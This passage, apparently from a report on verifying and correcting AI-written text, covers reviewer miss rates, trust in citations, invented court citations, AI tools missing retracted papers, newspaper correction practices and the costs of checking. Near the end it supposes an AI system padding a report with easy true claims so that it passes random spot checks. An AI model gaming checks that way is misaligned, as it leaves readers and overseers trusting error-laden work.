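A majority vote would therefore miss about 52 per cent. The miss rate in this group also rose in the experiment as the researchers increased the number of votes from one to seven. When more of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed fewer than half of them and voting helped.

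If the same effect applies to text, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as AI reports improve. Reading a date on a page is easier than recognizing a cancerous cell, so reviewers might not miss half the errors. But a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 40 claims has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and may read its source less carefully.

### Citations raise trust, but few people open them

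In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but trusted answers with valid citations the most. They didn't trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

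People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. "Checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even this count overstates how much they verified. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Seeing the address may have been enough to remove the unearned trust, or the people who looked may have been more suspicious from the start.

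*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans, in which invented or broken references raised trust just as much as valid ones. The random links in the ChatGPT experiment were visibly wrong because their addresses had nothing to do with the question, whereas an invented reference usually looks right until somebody tries to open it.

Few people check what an AI has written, even when their task is to judge whether an answer is accurate. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students that task with nine AI systems, and most of the students' satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. Pew Research Center followed the ordinary browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and 12,593 of their 68,879 searches produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's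 AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined logs from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists.

| Who | What they used | How often they looked at a source |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | Google's AI summaries | Clicked a cited source on 1% of visits |
| Paid participants | ChatGPT with citations added | Saw the address for 10% of answers |
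| Students judging accuracy | Nine AI systems | Clicked about 12% of the time at most |
| Users of Asta | One of its research tools | Clicked a link in at least 15% of reports |

The rates have different denominators, so they can't be ranked precisely. The search figures also include many people who only wanted a quick answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked ordinary results on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent without one, but warns that this doesn't show the summaries caused the difference.

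People also click for reasons other than verification. Users of Asta clicked more in reports that a language model rated high quality (5.5 per cent) than in those it rated low quality (3.8 per cent). They were probably following up interesting papers, so the weaker reports got less scrutiny.

Scholars have the same habit. A 2003 analysis of how misprints spread, cited in *sciwrite-lint* (2026), estimated that authors copy 70 to 90 per cent of their citations from other reference lists without reading the originals. Singha Roy and colleagues found that research agents often don't open the pages they cite either. A citation can therefore get from a search engine into a published paper without anyone reading the source.

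### Twenty-six quotations in a book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. In *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he says that 26 quotations did not hold up, although the book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

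Rosenbaum used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine the language. He believes it "fixed" some quotations during the 15 months of editing. One attributed words to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said. The editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. People caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and false document numbers, but missed some of the errors that read smoothly.

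Checking every quotation against a recording, transcript or published page after the last edit would have caught the altered ones. The rounds of editing couldn't replace that check, because a polished quotation gives an editor less reason to be suspicious than a clumsy one. Rosenbaum accepts that the checking was his responsibility, and for the new edition he texted Swisher to confirm her words.

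Similar errors have reached newsrooms. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for Press Gazette, includes a quotation that the New York Times attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre but that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. Searching for the exact words in a recording or transcript would have exposed the error. A support check might have missed it, because an accurate summary would match his views.

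The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist. Nobody became suspicious until the supposed author sent an invoice in a different name. Wired caught "Margaux Blanchard", a fake freelancer, the same way. Editors had no pressing reason to doubt the author while judging the text, but payment required a real name. Checking the writer's identity when the column arrived would have exposed the fake before publication.

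Some of Tobitt's other cases would have passed any fact-check. The Australian site Crikey took down articles because their writer had used ChatGPT to edit them, which the site's rules forbade. An editor can discover this kind of use only by asking the writer or looking at earlier drafts.

### Invented cases in court

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-invented material, most of it citations of cases that don't exist. It listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out invented material that nobody noticed and most mere accusations.

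Looking up each case in a legal database would have revealed the missing ones in minutes. Some lawyers evidently assumed the software had done this. Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist tools that retrieve real legal documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools.

Lawyers have a stronger reason to look up an opponent's citations than most readers of AI text have to check what they read, which may be one reason these errors come to light so often in court. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge's warning that such errors waste the time and money of the other side and the court. Another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes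 win despite the invented citations because they were right on the merits.

Scientific papers don't have an opponent of this kind. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* examines 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Two of the citations named the author as "Firstname Lastname". Searching for the titles would have exposed the fakes, but the conference's review process didn't include a systematic citation check. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7 per cent of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5 per cent of 94 authors said they pasted references in without checking them. Authors and reviewers may each have relied on the other to keep bad references out.

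### Putting the passage beside the claim

People might check more if checking took less effort. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 members of the public, who judged AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer, which the instructions described as a different AI checking the answer.

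| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. People accepted 71.5 per cent of answers with the whole article, 64.7 per cent with the paragraphs and 86.5 per cent with the explanation. These acceptance rates, together with the overall accuracy and the 30 per cent error rate, determine the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

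Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who read the explanations caught only about two in five wrong answers, roughly half the rate of those who saw the paragraphs. They did better on correct answers, which offset the missed errors in the overall accuracy figure.

The researchers told the model to justify each answer, which gave its explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people. The model sometimes objected to an answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. A model that argued both sides might mislead people less. Professional checkers, who care more about the result than paid volunteers do, might also be harder to persuade.

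Passages worked best for short facts, such as where a study took place. For summaries and lists, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. This fits the problem of lost qualifications, since a reviewer can confirm from three paragraphs that a regulator closed part of a case on 3 March, but needs the rest of the document to judge whether a conclusion about the whole case is fair.

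Highlighting can make people worse at spotting an AI's mistakes. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model marks the facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. People checked answers nearly 25 per cent faster with the highlights, but they recognized only 55 per cent of the wrong answers, fewer than without highlights, because the marks made answers look well supported. A safer tool would use ordinary software to copy the passage from the source, so that the model that wrote the claim doesn't also control what the reviewer notices.

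### Choosing what to check first

A general warning does little to direct a reviewer's attention. In one of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, people were better at finding errors in three kinds of task when they were told where the system tended to fail. A useful warning for a research agent might be "This system often gets the dates of court decisions wrong."

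Software could also rank claims by how likely they are to be wrong, but a model's stated confidence alone ranks them poorly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that models' confidence in multiple-choice answers was usually higher when the answers were correct. Yet all eight models were overconfident on questions that included images. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the largest gap was almost 60. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence claims will therefore miss errors that a model stated with high confidence.

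To solve this, the researchers divide answers into groups by confidence and check a random sample from each. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, they could typically estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy to within about 2.5 points using 200 checks. When they sampled equal numbers from each group, the typical error was 4.6 points because too many checks went to small groups.

In a report with 300 claims, a reviewer could check the 60 that would do the most damage if wrong, as GIJN's guide suggests, and then a random 40 of the other 240. If two of those 40 are wrong, the 240 probably contain about a dozen errors. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from a few to about 40, but even a rough estimate can show that too many errors are among the claims ranked as less damaging.

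Colouring uncertain passages for ordinary readers is less promising. In Li and Aral's experiment, marking the system's confidence lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low. Prompts for critical thinking don't all work equally well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who answered "what if" questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing accepted more of its errors than people who examined its assumptions. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt.

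### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Nobody knows the detection rate at Der Spiegel, because counting the errors a reviewer finds doesn't show how many the reviewer misses. An editor can estimate the rate by planting errors. Suppose an editor hides 20 errors in a long report, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 errors that were already there. The reviewer's detection rate is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent, so the report probably had about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 errors of its own, of which about ten remain.

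If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate will overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors. Irons and colleagues asked a language model for plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the length and detail of the correct ones. An editor could do the same, but would need to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure every one is removed before publication.

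Planted items can also counteract the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues tested this on an online platform where 290 people competed for prizes by classifying pictures of blood cells. A third of the pictures had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on those. In the rest, 20 per cent of the cells were cancerous. When 20 per cent of the known pictures were cancerous too, people missed about 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells in the rest. When half of the known pictures were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

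Asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous gave better results than asking for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers used the pictures with known answers to correct for each person's bias, averaged nine people's estimates and corrected the average again. The combined estimates missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells, compared with 28 per cent for nine people's combined yes-or-no answers, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of healthy cells. The second correction was essential, because correcting only the individual estimates made misses more common. Few publishers could afford nine reviewers per claim, but a single reviewer could still record "70 per cent sure" instead of a tick.

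### A record for every quotation

None of these aids would reliably have prevented the quotation errors in Rosenbaum's book unless somebody compared each quotation with its source. A publisher can require a record of that comparison, much as Time's coloured dots recorded the basis for each word. Software can compare quotations with web pages and transcripts, leaving a person to check recordings and any quotations that don't match.

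A bare statement that someone checked a source is weaker than a record of the check. UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who trusts the software can sign such a statement without looking anything up. A record that must include the speaker's exact words, the sentences around them, and the page or minute where they appear is harder to complete without opening the source. The record should also cover only the wording that somebody compared with the source, so that any later change to the quotation, by a person or by software, requires another check.

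## Corrections after publication

Some errors get past every check, and a publication can correct them only after people have read them. Newspapers organized corrections about a decade before Time hired its first checker. In 1912 Ralph Pulitzer, publisher of the New York World, spoke at Columbia University about "honest inaccuracies", and soon afterwards his paper founded a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play. According to *The Rise and Fall of Facts*, the bureau focused on catching deliberate fakery and publishing apologies.

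New New Journalism's *Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play* (2018) recounts how the head of the bureau noticed that every shipwreck story in the World featured a cat that had survived. A reporter explained that one wrecked ship really had carried a cat, and that city editors had scolded the rival reporters who left it out. The next ship had no cat, but cats kept appearing in the stories. The bureau found the cause by comparing many stories, whereas correcting one would have fixed only that story.

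Newspapers later gave corrections a fixed place. Most of the ten American papers in Maier's follow-up study printed them on the second or third page, although one put them beside the obituaries, according to Newswatch. The New York Times began printing a phone number and email address for complaints every day. Its corrections rose from about one a day in 1982 to almost nine by 2004. Slate's media critic thought the paper had become better at inviting complaints, not worse at reporting. A short corrections column may only mean that nobody is looking for errors. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports.

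### Rules for changing a published story

A newspaper can't change a printed copy, so the error and the correction both survive. On a website, an editor can replace a wrong sentence without leaving a trace, or delete the whole article, which the journalist Craig Silverman calls "scrubbing". News organizations have written rules to prevent this, but the rules differ on how serious an error must be before readers hear about it:

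| | New York Times | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a notice | Any factual error, even one that an editor fixes within seconds | A material inaccuracy; editors fix small errors, such as a misspelled name, without a notice |
| Where the notice goes | At the foot of the article | At the end of the text, with the date of the change |
| What happens to the old wording | The editor replaces it, and the notice describes the error | The editor replaces it, and the article normally stays online |

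The Times rules come from Concord Monitor (2025) and *How to handle online news corrections*, and the BBC's come from a BBC page archived in 2018. Suppose both outlets reported that the regulator closed the part about ferry prices on 5 March, and then changed the date to 3 March. The Times would have to tell its readers about the change, while a BBC editor would first have to decide whether the two-day difference mattered.

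The Associated Press requires its staff to use the word "correction" rather than softer terms such as "fixes" or "minor edits". According to a 2013 Washington Post memo quoted by Poynter (2013), the paper's corrections generally state exactly what was wrong. A reader who sees only the right version may not realize which earlier belief to drop, though some journalists had believed that they shouldn't repeat the error.

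Misleading impressions are harder to correct than wrong facts. A Times editor told Columbia Journalism Review that the paper typically handles them with an editor's note, for example when a reporter didn't ask someone for a response. These notes can take days or months to appear. An overstated conclusion will probably take as long to correct, because no single word in it is wrong.

Newsrooms don't always follow their own rules. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* quotes an adviser to newsrooms who says that many reporters don't know their employer's policy and that editors apply it inconsistently. Saving Journalism's *What Happens When The NYT and The New Yorker Make Mistakes* criticizes The New Yorker for quietly changing wording and adding only a vague note, after most of an article's readers have already seen it. The Guardian replaced one article in Tobitt's list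 with a notice that it had removed the piece "for editorial reasons", so readers can't tell from the notice what to stop believing.

Someone who is unhappy with a publication's answer to a complaint may have nowhere else to take it. The BBC is an exception, because people can take complaints about its online articles to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, after the BBC has dealt with them. But Ofcom can only give an opinion and has no power to enforce it, according to its *BBC Online Material* (2017, updated July 2026). After an outside group argued that online corrections could take too long, the BBC also tightened its own rules to require staff to acknowledge serious errors "in a timely manner", according to its *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation*.

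### Errors nobody reports and errors nobody fixes

Maier's follow-up study shows that newspapers seldom correct their errors. He took 1,220 stories in which a source had found a factual error, looked for corrections in the same papers, and found 23. No paper corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its flawed stories. Most of the errors were minor, and he doesn't think a newspaper should correct every one.

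The low rate has two separate causes. About nine in ten sources never told the paper. Some thought the error too small, others that a correction would do little good, and a few feared that the paper would retaliate. But the papers also ignored most of the people who did complain:

| Did the source tell the paper? | Stories with errors | Stories corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 130 | 4 (3.1%) |
| No | 1,090 | 19 (1.7%) |
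| All | 1,220 | 23 (1.9%) |

Fixing either problem alone would have left most errors in place. If every source had complained and the papers had made corrections at the same rate as they did for the 130 stories that drew complaints, they would have corrected about 38 stories. If they had instead corrected all 130, plus the 19 they corrected without a complaint, the total would have been 149, or 12 per cent. A correction system needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on complaints, and someone responsible for answering the complaints it receives.

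Some of the 126 unsuccessful complaints may have been mistaken or may never have reached the right person. But the Washington Post had a similar problem in 2009, when its ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them about five years old. He wrote that reporters and editors could neglect such requests with little consequence. The Post cut the backlog after summoning 30 people for what it called remedial training.

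The American Press Institute warns that journalists who fear discipline may hide their errors, so nobody learns from them. The New York Times therefore praises writers who volunteer corrections to their own stories, and the San Francisco Chronicle treats failing to respond to a reported error as a breach of duty. Both policies discourage silence about errors instead of punishing the errors themselves. Time, by contrast, berated its checkers every week for errors in print.

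Corrections also seldom explain what went wrong. Two journalism professors at Iowa State University found that only 30 per cent of published corrections specified when the error had happened, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*. Very few described how it had happened, and almost none said how the paper would prevent another. Publications reserve such explanations for scandals. Nieman Lab's *How do newsrooms talk to readers when they’ve really screwed up?* (2022) describes a study of 30 long public apologies. One was the New York Times's 7,262-word account of how its reporter Jayson Blair had deceived it, for which the paper conducted more than 150 interviews.

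### What a correction does to readers

People who see a clear correction usually believe it. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. In a second feed, each person saw the CBC retract the story, a critic question it, both, or neither. Among those who saw neither, 63.3 per cent thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. The critic reduced this to 53.2 per cent and the CBC's retraction to 19.0 per cent.

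The retraction also lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, a much smaller change than the one in belief. The critic alone lowered trust by 0.06 points, and the critic followed by the retraction lowered it by 0.14. An outlet that cares only about its reputation therefore has a reason to stay quiet even after someone has noticed the error, which may help explain why newspapers publish so few corrections.

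These results probably overstate what an ordinary correction achieves. Freitag and colleagues showed people the retraction soon after the story, whereas a reader of a news site has to return to the article and scroll to the end to see a correction. The CBC's message was also blunter than the critic's, because the CBC admitted that the reporting had fallen short, while the critic only asked why anyone had trusted the source.

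A retraction doesn't entirely undo what people learned from the original. In the experiments in *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025), people changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after equivalent new information, and they took longer and made more mistakes. The researchers think retractions are harder to reason about. A correction that gives the right date should therefore work better than one that only withdraws the wrong date. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* adds that corrections help most when people recognize that the statement was corrected earlier, which supports the Post's practice of repeating the error.

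### Retracted papers that stay in use

Science has a more formal correction system than journalism. A journal publishes a retraction notice, databases mark the paper, and Retraction Watch keeps a searchable list. Authors still cite retracted work, however. Retraction reduces citations of clinical trials on average, but it often comes too late to prevent much of the damage. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* reports on 172 trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Where journals took action, their notices appeared an average of five years after publication and had little effect on citations.

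In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and searched for every review that had included their data, finding 847. They reproduced 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of separate trials into one estimate, and then recalculated them without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4 per cent of cases, and the result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0 per cent. Analyses of only a few trials were the most susceptible to these changes. Reviews with distorted conclusions had supplied evidence for 157 medical guideline documents.

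Telling authors that they have cited a retracted paper has achieved surprisingly little. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided about 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. For one group, a program called RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited the papers. After a year, the two groups showed no significant difference in new citations. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6 per cent hadn't known about any of the retractions in their email. The emails may have failed partly because they went to people who had already cited a paper, while others who got no warning went on to cite it.

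Authors are also slow to correct their published work. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues contacted authors about 86 reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials. The findings of about half would probably change without those trials. Emailing three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections, and a year later only nine publications had been corrected. Marking an affected publication warns readers even if its authors never reply, and Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should do this until the authors have resolved the problem.

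### Do AI research tools notice retractions?

A language model without web access seldom identifies a retracted paper as retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models identified only 12 to 18 per cent of them as retracted, and the reasons they gave were usually wrong. All three missed the same 125 papers, so combining their answers would have helped little. False alarms were rare, at about one in a thousand answers about papers that had not been retracted.

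Web access helps if the system looks for the retraction. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025 in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. The tools sold for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. The marking was strict, since "heavily criticized" counted as a wrong answer. But even in the first two tasks, where a tool only had to avoid recommending the retracted paper without a warning, SciSpace failed for eight papers and Copilot for two.

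A tool can also avoid retracted papers by inventing references instead. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek which study had reached a certain conclusion about stem cells, when the right answer was a retracted paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers and mentioned the retraction in roughly half of all its answers. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 answers.

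In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Aaron Tay compares how AI research tools handle a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. Ai2 ScholarQA, which apparently relied on what other papers said about a study, flagged the famous retraction but missed the obscure one. Undermind missed the famous retraction but flagged the obscure one, because its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. A third tool, scite, labelled a paper as retracted in its search results, but its AI assistant summarized the same paper without a warning. Two papers are too few to establish how often each tool fails, and the tools have changed since, but it is clear that the label in the database didn't reach the model that wrote the answer, just as a citation can be lost from a research agent's notes.

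Chatbots can also miss retractions in uploaded files. When Tay gave ChatGPT and Gemini a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages and asked for a summary, neither mentioned the retraction. He recommends that developers look up every paper in Retraction Watch's free database and exclude retracted ones by default. If a user needs a retracted paper, perhaps to study the fraud, ordinary software should label it as retracted rather than relying on the model to do so.

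Checking a paper's status before citing it won't reveal whether it will be retracted later. The retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied were typically retracted 21 months after publication. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that an AI system can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses in less time than that, and proposes that developers score such systems on how they handle retractions. Even a system that checks a paper's status on the day it writes a report will need to warn its users if the status changes later.

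### Why an AI answer is harder to correct

The usual corrections system works for AI text that somebody publishes. In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after the BBC complained about one that falsely reported a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC could complain because the summary had appeared under its name on many people's phones. Early that year Bloomberg also corrected dozens of AI-written summaries, which appeared at the top of its own articles, where editors and readers could see them.

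Most AI answers reach one person. If a private report wrongly states that the ferry company's director resigned, the director will never see it. In Maier's study, the people who knew the facts could read the story. With a private report, only the user can complain, and users seldom open the sources. They can usually press a thumbs-down button, but this sends feedback to the AI company and doesn't alert anyone else who got the same error.

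The next user to ask the same question may get a different answer. When Labenbacher and colleagues asked each question twice, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right for 3 to 25 per cent of questions, depending on the tool. A provider that can't reproduce an error may conclude that the error has gone away. There is also no public archive where an outsider could look up the system's past answers.

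One bad source can also spread much further than before. The newspaper that misprinted the closing date as 13 March could correct its own article in a minute, but the correction wouldn't change any report that had already copied the date. The retracted trials spread this way even among careful authors who publish everything they write. When reports are private, nobody outside the provider can follow the citations.

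### How a provider could correct its reports

A provider of research agents has one advantage over a medical journal, because its software wrote every report and can record what each one relied on. Suppose a provider has produced 50,000 reports when the newspaper corrects its date. The numbers below are invented, but the steps use methods that already exist separately.

When the agent writes a claim, the system stores it with the source passage, the page's address, the time it read the page, and a fingerprint of the page. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. Without it, an investigator who followed the address after a correction would find the corrected article and wrongly conclude that the agent had misread it.

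The system can then look for errors without waiting for a complaint. It regularly reopens the pages that its reports rely on most and checks papers against Retraction Watch's list. On news sites, software can search for the word "correction", which is easier when publishers follow the Associated Press's rule of always using that word. If an editor changes the date without a notice, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the system can compare the old passage with the new one. Most changes will be harmless, such as a new advertisement, so the system should compare only the passages that support a claim.

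Anyone should be able to file a complaint, not only the user who received the report. The ferry company's director might hear about the false resignation from a customer who forwards one paragraph. A form should accept the paragraph, an explanation of what is wrong and any evidence, and give the complaint a number and a deadline for a reply. As at the New York Times, someone should first decide whether the complaint has merit and send hard cases to a researcher. The person who decides shouldn't have a bonus that depends on a low error count.

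The investigator next compares the claim with the stored passage to find the cause of the error, which determines how far to search. If the passage has the wrong date, the source was wrong and every report that used it is suspect. If the passage is right but the claim is wrong, the agent misread it, and the investigator should look for other reports in which the same version of the agent read similar pages. If there is no passage, the agent may have invented the claim. Closing the complaint after fixing only the one report could leave related errors in others.

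In the ferry case, the source was wrong. The records show that agents opened the newspaper's article for 600 reports, and 80 of those gave the wrong date. The search must also include the five websites that copied the newspaper and the encyclopedia that copied one of them, which adds 40 more. The system can find these only if it has recorded each claim's origin.

The system then corrects the date in the 120 reports and retests every conclusion that depended on it, as Xu and colleagues did when they removed the retracted trials. It shouldn't rewrite each report from the beginning, because a new run would change many unrelated sentences and could introduce new errors. In 105 reports, only the date changes. In the other 15, the agent had concluded that the regulator acted after the company published its annual results on 10 March. The regulator actually acted a week before the results were published,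 so those 15 reports need a new conclusion, which a person should check.

Users should hear about both kinds of change. For the 105, a dated note in the report is enough. The other 15 users should also get a message that gives the old claim, the new claim, the reason and the conclusions it affects. RetractoBot's results suggest that a message alone won't do much, so the provider should also mark the report itself until the user has seen the change. It should keep the old version too, since the user may have quoted it. The provider can't update a copy pasted into a memo, but the user can forward the notice.

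Keeping these records risks users' privacy, because a list of someone's research questions can reveal an illness or a planned business deal. Software can match a page to the reports that used it without showing the reports to staff. Users should also be able to delete their records if they accept that they will get no more corrections. A provider could also delete the records after a fixed period, as Time did with its checking files, though a few months would be too short to catch retracted papers.

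Finally, the provider publishes its errors. A public log can describe the false claim, its source, the cause and the number of reports affected without identifying any user. The log should also include how many complaints arrived, how many the provider upheld and how long it took to resolve them. Those numbers can't serve as an error rate, because a provider that makes complaining difficult will look more accurate, so the provider also needs to check a random sample of claims. Suppose it upholds 40 complaints in a month when its agents write two million claims, and reviewers find 30 errors in a random 1,000 of those claims. The agents probably made about 60,000 errors, or 1,500 for every complaint the provider upheld.

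## How automation changes the cost of errors

Publishers and AI companies have to decide which checks are worth paying for, since a check costs money even if the claim is right, while a missed error does so only if somebody relies on the claim. Automation changes that decision because it makes text much cheaper to write and some checks much cheaper to run, but hardly changes the price of other checks.

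### When a check pays for itself

Checking a claim is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs:

**Error rate × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of checking + average cost of repairs and false alarms**

The loss avoided by catching an error is the damage it would have done if it had reached the reader. Repairing the error takes work because somebody has to find the right fact, and so does a false alarm, because somebody has to check a claim that turns out to be correct.

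Suppose that software checks a report with 200 claims, with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, the report has ten errors and the software catches eight. It also flags 5 per cent of the 190 correct claims, or 9.5 on average. Only 8 of its 17.5 flags, or 46 per cent, are real errors. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates:

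| Claims that are wrong | Errors | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are real errors | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 16 | 9 | 64% | $6.70 |
| 5% | 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 46% | $8.50 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% | $23 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 10 | 2% | $186 |

The last column assumes that the software costs 2 cents per claim and that a person paid $30 an hour spends five minutes on each flag and another five repairing each real error.

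The number of false alarms barely changes, because most of the claims are correct in every row. So when the writer makes fewer errors, users of the same checker spend a larger share of their checking time on false alarms. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 1 per cent for 46 per cent of flags to mark real errors at a 1 per cent error rate.

Most of the money goes to the person who examines the flags. If the software were free, removing an error at the 1 per cent rate would still cost about $20. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would lower that to less than $11. A developer should therefore usually prefer a more accurate checker to a cheaper one.

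False alarms are common. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a human review of the labels that VeriScore, an automatic checker, gave to AI-written claims. Reviewers confirmed 97 per cent of the "supported" labels but only 65 per cent of the "unsupported" ones, so about one in three "unsupported" labels was a false alarm.

The cost of an error also varies widely between claims, which an average doesn't show. At a 1 per cent error rate, checking a claim whose error would cost $5 prevents an average loss of 4 cents, while the false alarms alone cost 12 cents. Checking a claim that could lead to a $50,000 lawsuit prevents an average loss of $400, which would pay for 13 hours of a checker's time. This is the reasoning behind GIJN's advice to start with the claims that could do the most damage.

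### What a clean sample proves

An editor who can't afford to check all 200 claims might check 20 at random. If the report has ten errors, the chance that none of them is in the sample is:

**(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (171 ÷ 191) = 0.34**

Each fraction is the chance that the next error falls outside the sample, given that the earlier ones did. With only two errors, the calculation has two fractions, and the chance of missing both errors is 0.81. If the checker also overlooks one in five of the errors it examines, that chance rises to 0.85.

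Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how much a reader should trust a document after its sample turns out clean. Their formula uses *p* for the probability that the document was free of errors to begin with, and *q* for the probability that a document with errors passes the check:

**Probability that a document is free of errors after passing = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × q]**

Suppose the 200-claim report is equally likely to have no errors or ten. If an editor checks 20 claims at random and finds no errors, the probability that the whole report has none rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the alternative is two errors rather than ten, the same result raises the probability only to 55 per cent. To reach 90 per cent in that case, the editor would have to check 133 claims and find no errors.

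The reliability of a spot check depends as much on the size of the document as on the size of the sample. Bańka and Chudziak built sets of claims already known to be true or false, put two false claims in each unreliable set, and checked five claims at random. When they increased the sets from 10 claims to 80 by adding true ones, the share of unreliable sets that passed rose from 22 to 88 per cent. The probability that a passing set was reliable fell from 82 to 53 per cent. An AI system that pads a report with easy, true statements could therefore make the report more likely to pass without removing any errors.

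A longer report written by AI will probably have more errors. When Bańka and Chudziak fixed the share of bad claims in each unreliable set at 20 per cent, the same increase in size lowered the probability only from 82 to 76 per cent. The model also assumes a perfect checker and treats every error as equally serious. Random samples are good for estimating how many errors a system makes, but a small sample can't show that a particular report has none.

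### What checks cost in 2026

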